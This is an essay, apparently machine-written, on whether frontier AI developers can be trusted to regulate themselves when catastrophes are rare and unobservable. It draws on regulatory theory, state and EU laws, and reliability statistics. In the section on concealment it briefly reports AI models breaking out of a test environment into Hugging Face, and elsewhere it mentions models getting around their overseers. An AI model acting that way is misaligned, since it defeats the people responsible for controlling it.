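# Unobservable catastrophic outcomes and the self-regulation of frontier AI

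## Two findings about regulation that conflict over rare disasters

Self-regulation means that firms, alone or as an industry, write, apply and enforce their own rules with no legal duty to do so. It was the first form of control over the severe risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2023, the companies that train these models ("developers") began publishing rules to limit the chance that a model contributes to a catastrophic outcome, such as mass casualties, comparable economic loss, or lasting loss of human control over AI systems. No such outcome has happened yet, so nobody can check the rules against an accident record.

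Two findings from research on regulation seem to conflict when the harm is a rare disaster. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that a government that cannot measure the harm it wants to prevent often does better to oversee how firms manage the risk than to dictate results or equipment. But self-regulation seems to work mainly where outsiders can see how well firms perform, because customers, insurers and officials can then reward careful firms and punish careless ones. Catastrophes from AI would be rare and might come late, so regulators have reason to rely on what developers know, but equal reason to doubt that developers will act on it.

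### Plans, actions and results

Coglianese and Lazer classify regulation by the stage of a firm's work that it targets. Technology-based regulation targets the acting stage and prescribes equipment or steps, as when a food code requires a restaurant to heat chicken to a set temperature. Performance-based regulation targets the output. The law limits the bacteria in the chicken served, and the restaurant chooses how to stay under the limit. Management-based regulation targets the planning stage. The restaurant must work out where food could become contaminated, write procedures to prevent it, and keep records of whether staff follow them.

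The United States adopted management-based rules for meat and poultry plants in 1996, partly because inspectors who judge carcasses by sight and smell can't detect microbes. Each plant must list its hazards, pick the points in production where it can control them, set its own limit for each point, and plan what to do when a reading passes the limit. Government inspectors may read the plan and records and sample the food. A regulator worried about AI catastrophes has no equivalent to sample, so chemical safety is a closer comparison. After an accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators later required firms that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write procedures for normal operation and emergencies, and audit their own compliance every three years.

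Technology-based and performance-based rules are both hard to apply to frontier AI. A performance-based rule against causing a catastrophe detects a failure only after the catastrophe has happened. Technology-based rules go out of date quickly, and it is hard to decide which models they should cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Around the time the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics and was almost certainly below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should often focus more on a developer's procedures and activities than on the properties of its models, which is close to management-based regulation.

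### Who can compel and who can punish

A developer that regulates itself may document the same hazards, tests and safeguards as one under management-based regulation. But if the rules become expensive to follow, the self-regulating firm can rewrite or drop them, and only its board, staff, customers, insurers or a trade association can object. Under management-based regulation, a legislature requires the firm to have a plan, and a regulator or court can punish it for having a bad plan or none at all.

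Some laws require firms to make plans but not to follow them. Massachusetts, for example, requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the public cannot read it. Coglianese and Lazer still count this as management-based regulation, on the theory that a firm that has to look for savings will find some worth making.

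Coglianese and Lazer use the term "management-based regulation" for what other scholars have called "enforced self-regulation" and "mandated self-regulation", so a recommendation of "self-regulation" can actually be a recommendation of law. *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) distinguishes self-regulation proper from meta-regulation, in which government deliberately steers firms' efforts to control themselves. Here "self-regulation" always means the kind without a legal duty.

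Separating the terms partly resolves the conflict. Coglianese and Lazer were defending a legal duty backed by sanctions. They also warned that firms will probably not carry out costly plans if the regulator cannot get them to build public goals into their plans and then act on them. The hard question remains whether a regulator who never sees the outcome can tell good management from a good imitation of it.

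### Five reasons why an outcome may be unobservable

An outcome is unobservable to a party if that party cannot measure it in time to act on it. A regulator can be unable to observe a harm that is obvious to the firm causing it. At least five obstacles can make an outcome unobservable, and which parties are affected depends on the obstacle.

The outcome may be rare. A reactor meltdown is obvious when it happens, but nobody could have observed beforehand how likely it was. If ten developers each ran a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe per year, the first catastrophe would take a century on average, and a developer with ten times the risk of its rivals would probably look the same as them for decades. The regulator, the rivals and the public therefore can't judge a developer's risk from its record. Neither can the developer, although it may know things about its own safeguards that bear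 on the odds.

When a decision causes harm only years later, none of the four parties can see the harm when the decision is made, but some learn of it sooner than others. The developer usually runs the tests and so gets the first hints, while the public tends to learn last. Delay also weakens punishment, since by the time the harm appears the managers may have left and the firm may have closed.

Sometimes everybody can see the harm and nobody can say who caused it. A regulator who counts the dead but cannot assign them to a firm has no performance to judge. Rivals and the public are in the same position, and so are victims who want to sue. The developer may be better off if it keeps records of how people used its model. If the model runs on someone else's computers, as models with openly released weights do, the developer may have no such records. (Weights are the numbers, adjusted in training,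 that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.)

Concealment differs from rarity because the firm sees the outcome and hides it from outsiders. Inspection and whistleblower protection can fix this, but they help much less with rarity, because the firm has no secret accident rate to reveal. Regulators can also lack information when nobody has deliberately hidden it. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

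Finally, an outcome may leave nobody able to learn from it. Human extinction is the clearest case. A lasting loss of control over AI systems might be another, if people survived but could no longer change how anyone builds or runs the systems. Trial and error cannot work for such outcomes, because nobody could correct the mistake or avoid repeating it.

Three cases show how differently these obstacles combine. The third is hypothetical: somebody uses an AI model's help to make and release a pathogen.

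| Obstacle | Slow poison | Reactor accident | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | No, it harms many people steadily | Yes | Yes, with no case so far |
| Late | Yes, often by decades | No, apart from later cancers | Partly: the disease shows within weeks or months, perhaps years after the model's release |
| Cause hard to trace | Often | No, apart from later cancers | Yes, above all the model's share in it |
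| Easy to conceal | Yes, for a long time | Hardly | The disease no, the model's help yes |
| Nobody left to learn | No | No | Only at the extreme |

Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, typically appears decades after exposure to asbestos and has few other causes, so doctors can usually trace it. Asbestos also causes ordinary lung cancer, but when the patient smoked, doctors can rarely tell which exposure was to blame. American manufacturers had medical evidence of harm by the 1930s and kept much of it from their workers. The public eventually got an accident record, but the firms had their own first, so a regulator with access to company files could have acted much earlier.

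Reactor accidents are nearly the reverse of the asbestos case. The Soviet authorities said nothing in public for two days after the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, but then radiation alarms at a Swedish power station revealed it. Once a reactor has failed, investigators can reconstruct what happened and other operators can change their practice. The main obstacle to judging the risk is therefore that accidents are rare, so the operator knows little more about it than anyone else. Opening the company's files would help less than with asbestos, because they contain no count of past meltdowns.

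The pandemic is the worst of the three cases for a regulator. Years after Covid-19 began, scientists and governments were still disputing its origin. To blame a model for a pandemic, someone would have to establish both where the pandemic came from and whether the attacker would have succeeded without the model. A bill before the New York State Assembly (2026) illustrates the legal difficulty. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, through a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a biological weapon. But it excludes information already publicly accessible in substantially similar form, and it leaves developers free to argue that some other person or factor was responsible. The developer might be the only party with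 good evidence of how the attacker used the model, and it would also have the strongest motive to withhold that evidence.

### Safety frameworks and the laws behind them

The rules that developers began to publish in 2023 are now called safety frameworks. In a typical framework, the developer names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model has them. The New York bill gives a reasonable list of what else belongs in a framework. Its ten headings include outside assessment, the protection of unreleased weights against theft, responses to safety incidents, a review of the safeguards before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and the risk that a model in internal use gets around the people overseeing it. The developer decides what to write under each heading, and the bill does not define what level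 of capability is too high.

The same bill made a form of self-regulation mandatory. Its opening findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them were giving consistent and sufficient information. The bill therefore requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to write, publish and comply with a framework. The required frameworks are much the same as the voluntary ones, but the state can now punish a developer for breaking its own.

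California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must write, implement and publish a framework, according to the bill summary at CalMatters. They must also share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a bargain in which the law trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and empowers government to verify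 what they claim.

California has done less so far on verification. It has also passed a law that creates government-credentialed auditors, but no developer has to hire one, and no law sets a standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies on mandatory verification and on auditors who would work inside the companies. The state's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill, not yet passed, to slow AI development and tighten safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

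Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The January bill counted a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation, and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It let developers revise a framework if they published the new version and a justification within thirty days. This gives developers a reason to make their frameworks vaguer, since a vague framework is easier to comply with than a strict one. The bill also exempted incident reports from public-records requests, which would let the regulator see information that rivals and the public cannot.

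New York is still hiring for its AI oversight office, which got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

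The European Union's powers go further. Under its AI Act, providers of the most advanced models must take measures against several risks, including cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures. It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers may sign a voluntary code of practice or show in some other way that they comply with these duties, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways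 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The power to evaluate models matters most for the puzzle because it lets officials check a developer's written claims about a model against the model itself.

Whether arrangements like these are too strict, too lax or about right depends on what unobservable outcomes imply for self-regulation, and there are three main views. The first is that they favour it, since developers understand their models best and officials who cannot measure results will write bad rules. The second is that they make it unworkable, because outsiders cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one and competition rewards the one that spends less on care. The third favours supervised self-management, in which developers design their own risk processes and an outside body with real powers checks and enforces them. *From Principles to Rules*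 (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defends a version of this third view. It assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that diverge from the public interest. It also assumes that regulators lack expertise and information but can still judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules for it.

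## What years without a catastrophe can show

All three views start from the fact that no developer has yet caused a catastrophe. How much this proves is mostly a matter of arithmetic, and doesn't depend on which view is right. Experience is measured in developer-years. A developer-year is one developer operating for one year, so five developers that each operate for three years add up to fifteen.

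### The rule of three

Suppose a developer has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any given year. If the years are independent, its chance of going n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n. At a risk of 10% a year, the chance of fifteen developer-years without a catastrophe is about 21%, so such a record is weak evidence against a risk of that size. At 30% a year, the chance is about 0.5%, so the same record is strong evidence against a 30% risk.

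Statisticians conventionally look for the largest p that would still give a clean record a 5% chance, which means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For fifteen developer-years the answer is about 18%. Dividing three by the number of years gives an approximation, 20% here, that gets more accurate as n grows. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) argued in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that surgeons needed reminding of it. They looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

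To bring the bound down to 0.1% a year takes about 3,000 clean developer-years, or three centuries for ten developers.

The bound is also easy to misread as an estimate. Fifteen clean developer-years are compatible with a risk of 18%, but also with a risk of one in a million. A newcomer with two clean years has a bound of 78% only because its record is so short. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use the rule to compare two options can reach incoherent assessments.

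### Telling a careful developer from a dangerous one

Customers, insurers and regulators mostly want to compare developers. If a careful developer has a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year and a dangerous one has a 1% risk, their chances of going ten years without a catastrophe are 99.0% and 90.4%. The careful developer is therefore only 1.09 times as likely as the dangerous one to have a clean record.

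Under Bayes' rule, an observer starts with odds based on everything known beforehand and multiplies them by that factor to get updated odds. The last column of this table is for an observer who began with even odds.

| Clean years | Chance if careful | Chance if dangerous | Factor | Probability that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 1.09 | 52% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.5% | 1.57 | 61% |
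| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 2.47 | 71% |
| 254 | 77.6% | 7.8% | 10 | 91% |

It takes about 254 years without a catastrophe to raise the odds that a developer is the careful one by a factor of ten. A single year with a catastrophe lowers those odds by the same factor.

With factors this small, observers who disagree at the start will still disagree later. After ten years without a catastrophe, someone who was 90% sure that the developer was careful is 91% sure, and someone who was 10% sure is 11% sure. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the starting belief (the "prior") matters even with more data. In their example, a new contrast agent for medical scans caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients, while the old agent caused them in about 15 of every 10,000. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8% on the new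 agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. But an analyst who expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95% sure that it was at most five times as risky, would get a bound of 0.11%.

The analyst could defend that prior because radiologists had used the old agent for years, but frontier AI has no comparable predecessor. Claiming to know nothing does not solve the problem, because statisticians have several standard ways to represent ignorance, and these give different results when the count is zero. Winkler and colleagues found that with ten trials, the bound could range from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on which one the analyst chose.

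### Shared methods and changing models

The calculations so far assume that developer-years are independent and that the risk stays constant. Neither assumption fits frontier AI well.

Developers train their models in similar ways, hire from one another and copy each other's safeguards. If a shared method has a hidden flaw, they could all have clean records for years and then fail at about the same time. Fifteen developer-years from five such developers might therefore provide little more evidence than three years from one, which would raise the 95% upper bound on a developer's annual probability of catastrophe from 18% to about 63%.

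There is experimental evidence that separate teams make the same mistakes. Engineers once hoped to get very reliable software by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested this idea with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli (1993) report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

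Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give a formula for how much such dependence weakens the evidence from a clean record. It uses the average chance of failure and the chance that one failure is followed by another. If failure is more likely after a failure than on average, failures cluster, and so do successes. Suppose the average risk is 10% a year, but a year with a failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another. By their formula, fifteen clean years would occur 77% of the time, compared with 21% if the years were independent. In the extreme case, where the first year's outcome determines all the rest, fifteen clean years are no more evidence than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that assuming independence sometimes makes little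 or no difference and sometimes makes one far too large to ignore.

The assumption of constant risk is probably worse. A developer's record comes from models that it has since replaced, usually with more capable ones. Imagine a developer whose risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every year. It has an 88% chance of getting through seven years without a catastrophe, and that record would look reassuring just as its risk reached 12.8% in the eighth. A clean record doesn't show whether risk is rising like this or falling because safeguards are improving faster than capabilities, in which case the old record makes the developer look riskier than it is.

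*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much a safety record should count after conditions change, using the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The calculation assumes that the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and uses the most pessimistic starting beliefs consistent with that and a few other constraints. Under these assumptions, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. The car stays the same in this example, but when a developer replaces its model the system changes too, and people often disagree about whether the new model is "no worse" than the old one.

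Harm may also be delayed, so a year should count as one without a catastrophe only if any harm from it would have shown up by now. Some years in the record may not meet that condition.

### The same limit in safety-critical software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy that just met this standard would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one fail.

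The method still fails when bugs are fixed as they are found. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, but the remaining ones rarely cause failures, so they take a long time to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the failure data of one experimental program and estimated that the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the required reliability would take about 340,000 years to appear.

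Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. For an observer who starts with no opinion, a system that has run without failing has an even chance of running that long again. A thousand hours without failure therefore support even odds on another thousand, but are almost no evidence that the system will last a billion. They also considered a development method that has worked every time so far. After n successes in n projects, the same observer should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11 in 12 after ten projects. If a developer had released ten models under one safety framework without a catastrophe, this reasoning would still leave a one-in-twelve chance that the framework fails on the eleventh. Littlewood and Strigini thought their assumptions were, if anything, optimistic, because nobody has a good measure of how similar a new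 software project is to earlier ones.

Butler and Finelli considered two options, accepting a much lower standard of reliability or giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and disliked both. Butler's group at NASA preferred to change what engineers build. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler (1991) recommended designing a system so that engineers can prove its logic correct and measure everything else, such as how often components wear out, in a feasible time. They would choose a less capable design over a better one that nobody could check. In one of their examples, a computer with five redundant processors had to survive any single fault. Showing this by experiment would have taken more than a million deliberate faults, or almost two years of continuous testing, so they proposed a design that would allow a proof instead. They acknowledged that a proof can rest on false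 premises or incomplete requirements.

Littlewood and Strigini recommended simple designs that change little from one generation to the next, with the safety functions in separate, simple parts. They also suggested designing systems so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection has to get it from separate safeguards.

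Most of this advice is hard to follow for frontier AI. The models are neither simple nor close copies of their predecessors, and nobody has specified "does not contribute to a catastrophe" precisely enough to prove that a model meets it. The last recommendation is the most applicable. A developer can limit what a model can do and put independent safeguards around it, so that a catastrophe requires several failures. But the safeguards may share a weakness, as the 27 programs did, and a clean record is no better as evidence about that.

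One objection is that regulators certified software-heavy airliners without a billion hours of tests, and those airliners fly safely. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how such certification can be reasonable. When a regulator certifies a new type of aircraft, it needs confidence only in the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are flying. Good engineering and the test flights can supply that confidence. Six months without a failure then support confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet, and so on. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this reasoning for self-driving cars, which ties each stage of deployment to what the record so far can support.

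A developer could release a model in stages on the same principle, which would at least limit the damage from a bad one. But the method depends on having strong evidence of safety before the first stage and keeping the system much the same afterwards. A developer that replaces its model every few months keeps returning to the first stage, where nearly all the confidence in its safety has to come from something other than the record.

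Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought the message of their original paper still held twenty years later. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was now whether the simulation and the checks on its results were right. They also noted that following good practice does not guarantee a highly reliable system, and that the industry had collected little hard evidence of how well its practices worked. They argued that if society wants a system whose safety nobody can demonstrate, it should treat the decision as a political one about acceptable risk, and not overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

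### Judging developers and rules by their records

A developer therefore can't point to its years without a catastrophe as proof that self-regulation works. Critics can't use the record to show that it fails either, and the record counts against those who believe that the risk is enormous. The first fifteen developer-years without a catastrophe are hard to explain if each developer runs a 30% risk every year, but unsurprising if the risk is 1%.

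Even a catastrophe would not by itself show that the developer who caused it had been careless. Suppose that nine developers in ten are careful and each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, while the tenth is careless and has a 1% chance. If one of them causes a catastrophe, the chance that it was the careless one is only about 53%. Investigators might learn much more by looking at how the accident happened.

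Regulators have the same difficulty with their own rules. Even if a law cut the annual risk at each of ten developers from 1% to 0.1%, it would take about 25 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour "the law worked" over "the law did nothing" by ten to one. If the law only halved the risk, it would take about 46 years. Both figures assume that nothing else changes, but by then the developers, their models and probably the law would all be different. A regulator that wants to know sooner whether its rules work has to measure something else, such as test results or near misses, and show that it is connected to the risk.

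## The case that unobservable outcomes favour self-regulation

If a developer's record reveals so little about its risk, officials who write safety rules for developers can't easily find out whether the rules are right. A defender of self-regulation can turn this to advantage, in five steps:

1. Outsiders cannot measure a developer's risk of causing a catastrophe, so the law cannot set a limit on that risk and enforce it.
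2. Developers' methods vary and change too quickly for the law to prescribe safeguards.
3. Developers know better than officials what could go wrong with their models and how to prevent it.
4. Officials who cannot measure the risk cannot tell whether a developer is managing it well.
5. Government should therefore leave the risk to developers' own values and interests.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the usual kinds of regulation are ruled out when measurement is costly and firms vary, and they assume that firms know best how to reduce harm. They acknowledge that the difficulty of judging management is a weakness of their own proposal. They don't conclude that unobservable outcomes favour self-regulation. That conclusion is a reconstruction, though a theory of how employers control researchers lends it some support.

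### Costly measurement and dissimilar firms

Coglianese and Lazer assume that government should reach its goal at the lowest total cost, including what firms spend on compliance and what officials spend on research, monitoring and enforcement. If the officials' work cost nothing, any kind of rule would do, because they could prescribe exactly the right equipment for every firm or set the right tax on every harm. In practice their work is expensive, and the best kind of rule depends on two features of the industry.

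One feature is the cost of measuring harm. Officials need not measure it directly if they have a closely correlated proxy or can calculate it from something else. For example, they can work out a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. The other is how similar the firms are to one another and over time. If most firms work in much the same way and their technology is stable, officials can find a good method once and require everyone to use it.

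| | Similar firms, stable technology | Dissimilar firms or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm cheap to measure** | Performance-based or technology-based rules | Performance-based rules |
| **Harm costly to measure** | Technology-based rules | Management-based rules |

When harm is costly to measure and firms differ, Coglianese and Lazer see "a strong theoretical justification" for management-based regulation, other things being equal. Firms can usually work out how their actions lead to harm more easily than government can, so it makes sense for them to do the planning. But Coglianese and Lazer warn in the same passage that firms have little motive to pay for reducing harm to others, or to reveal what they know about it.

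Coglianese and Lazer apply this framework to chemical accidents, so a defender of self-regulation does not have to stretch it to cover rare disasters. There is no laboratory test for the safe handling of chemicals, and accidents are already improbable. The plants also vary greatly, and the federal worker-safety rule that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 facilities, from pharmaceutical factories to sewage works.

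Frontier AI fits the framework well on measurement. An inspector knows that a chemical plant exists, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently determine which AI systems a developer is using in-house, what those systems can do, or how staff use them. A law may let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they cannot send the demand to a company unless they know the law covers it. New York will require large developers to file disclosure statements. Both New York and California require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, which give officials more information, although the developers write the summaries themselves.

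The point about variety applies less well to frontier AI. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they use similar methods, so officials would not face anything like 25,000 different plants. The argument therefore has to rest mainly on how models change over time. A rule written for this year's models may be useless for next year's, even if all developers' models are similar.

### AI's variety and hidden harms

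Coglianese and Crum make this argument about AI as a whole in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). AI systems differ in their design, the data and settings used to train them, their uses, and the harm they can cause, and all of this keeps changing. Coglianese and Crum therefore think "guardrails", meaning fixed rules about designs or results, are usually the wrong model for regulation.

They give the example of a law that bans developers from using any data on race. A model could still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, which correlate with race, and the ban could make it harder for the developer to find and correct the bias. A prescriptive rule can therefore fail to prevent a harm and also hide it from the developer, who is best placed to notice it.

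Rules about results have a different problem because somebody has to define the result. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, Coglianese notes that voluntary standards tend to call for algorithms that are "fair", "safe" and "explainable", and asks how safe is safe enough. He accepts that officials can sometimes test AI as part of a larger system, such as by giving a car with AI-assisted brakes the same test as any other car. A general-purpose model has no single job that a test could cover, so passing one test gives little information about its other uses. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) also doubt liability after the event, because it too depends on monitoring and enforcement that would be difficult for such models.

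Coglianese and Crum think management-based regulation may often be the only practical option for harms that are hidden or hard to define. It can require a firm to define the harms, look for ones nobody has listed, and decide how to address them. The firm would record the purposes of its system and how the system might fail. It might also have to do red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, and set up channels for users to report harm after release. Coglianese and Crum compare this kind of regulation to a leash, which gives a dog room to explore but works only while someone is holding it.

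The harms that they describe in detail are mostly ones that somebody eventually sees, such as car crashes, biased hiring and suicides linked to social media. Extending their reasoning to catastrophes is a natural further step, since a catastrophe that has not happened yet is about as hidden as a harm can be. But this extension removes the feedback that their proposal can normally rely on, because a firm that manages the risk of car crashes badly will soon have crashes to learn from.

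One of Coglianese and Crum's examples also shows why a firm's expertise may not be enough. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but did not determine what she was or whether their paths would cross. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a regulator or outside auditor who reviewed the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. A reviewer would have known far less about the car than the company did, but would not have needed much expertise to ask for that.

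### How compulsion can discourage inquiry

So far the argument supports letting developers choose their methods. To support imposing no legal duty on them, it has to show that such a duty would add nothing or do harm. Coglianese and Lazer's model of a firm's decisions provides the best argument that a duty could do harm.

In the model, a firm first decides whether to plan, meaning to study a risk and work out what to do about it. Planning costs C<sub>p</sub>. The firm then learns M, its own gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and decides whether to go ahead. Since it does not know M at the start, it bases the decision to plan on the expected value, E(M). The government can influence both decisions through penalties. The firm expects a penalty of P<sub>1</sub> if it does not plan, and P<sub>2</sub> if it plans but does not carry out the plan. Each combines the size of the punishment with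 the chance of getting caught.

The firm therefore ends up with one of three payoffs:

- −P<sub>1</sub> if it does not plan
- −C<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>2</sub> if it plans and then shelves the plan
- M − C<sub>p</sub> if it plans and carries out the plan.

Once it has a plan, it will carry out the plan if M is greater than −P<sub>2</sub>, so it will accept a loss only to avoid a larger penalty. Without penalties, it plans if E(M) is greater than C<sub>p</sub> and carries out the plan if M is greater than zero. This gives four scenarios.

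| Scenario | Does planning pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the government must enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes: E(M) − C<sub>p</sub> > 0 | Yes: M > 0 | Nothing |
| B | No: E(M) − C<sub>p</sub> < 0 | Yes: M > 0 | Planning |
| C | Yes: E(M) − C<sub>p</sub> > 0 | No: M < 0 | Carrying out the plan |
| D | No: E(M) − C<sub>p</sub> < 0 | No: M < 0 | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer illustrate scenario A with a European scheme for environmental management, which many firms joined voluntarily. The theory was that pollution is often a sign of waste, so a firm that looks for it will save money. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is based on scenario B. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. In scenario C, a firm looks for savings and instead finds a way to cut pollution that would benefit the public but cost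 the firm money. Food safety is their example of scenario D. Because contaminated food is hard to trace to a particular plant, the plant has too little reason to look for hazards or to fix them.

Enforcement can change whether a firm plans, as well as whether it acts on what it finds. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will uncover a way to save $1 million, and otherwise expects to find nothing worth doing. Its expected gain before the cost of planning, E(M), is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover something that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. E(M) falls by $200,000, to minus $100,000. The firm would now refuse to plan even if planning were free, and the public would lose the improvements the firm would have made voluntarily.

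A defender of self-regulation can apply this to AI. Suppose a developer is considering an expensive study of whether its model could help somebody make a pathogen. The study might suggest a cheap safeguard that customers would welcome, or it might reveal a danger that the law would oblige the developer to fix before release. The second possibility gives the developer a reason to commission a shallow study or none at all. This matters more for an unobservable outcome than for an ordinary one, because if the developer does not look, there may be no accidents to alert anyone else.

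Some expert opinion also supports this case. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports an exercise in which experts judged ways to give developers better incentives. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards as the two most promising categories, and placed mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising. But the experts were judging feasibility as well as desirability, were unsure about most of the categories, and thought the federal government unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Their ranking is therefore only weak evidence that mandatory rules would work badly if a government did adopt and enforce them.

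In the model, the simplest way around the problem is to penalise firms for not planning. If planning costs $50,000 in the example above, the firm expects to lose $150,000 by planning, so it will plan if it expects a penalty of more than $150,000 for not doing so. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a requirement to carry out plans must be accompanied by at least some requirement to plan. They also mention subsidies, such as free training and expertise, for cases where planning is the only obstacle.

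The size of the penalty for shelving a plan matters too. The example assumes that the regulator can force the firm to spend the $2 million. If the firm expected a penalty of only $300,000 for shelving the plan, planning would still be worthwhile, with an expected gain of $20,000 after the $50,000 cost. The law would not discourage planning, but the public would not get the $2 million improvement either. California's fines may be in this range, since delaying a major model could cost a developer much more. The EU's turnover-based fines are large enough to change a developer's decision about safeguards, and therefore to make it wary of what it might find.

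All of these remedies require officials to tell a serious study from a superficial one. If they can't, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to write plans that minimise their own costs. A firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would never have spotted, particularly if the hazard is expensive to fix. It may therefore leave out the very hazards that only its expertise could uncover. Coglianese and Lazer also concede that whatever makes it hard for government to prescribe methods or results may make it hard to define good management. This concession is the most useful part of their article for a defender of self-regulation, because if officials can judge neither the outcome nor the management, a legal duty to manage well may produce a lot of paperwork and no extra safety.

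### Shared values when nobody can judge the work

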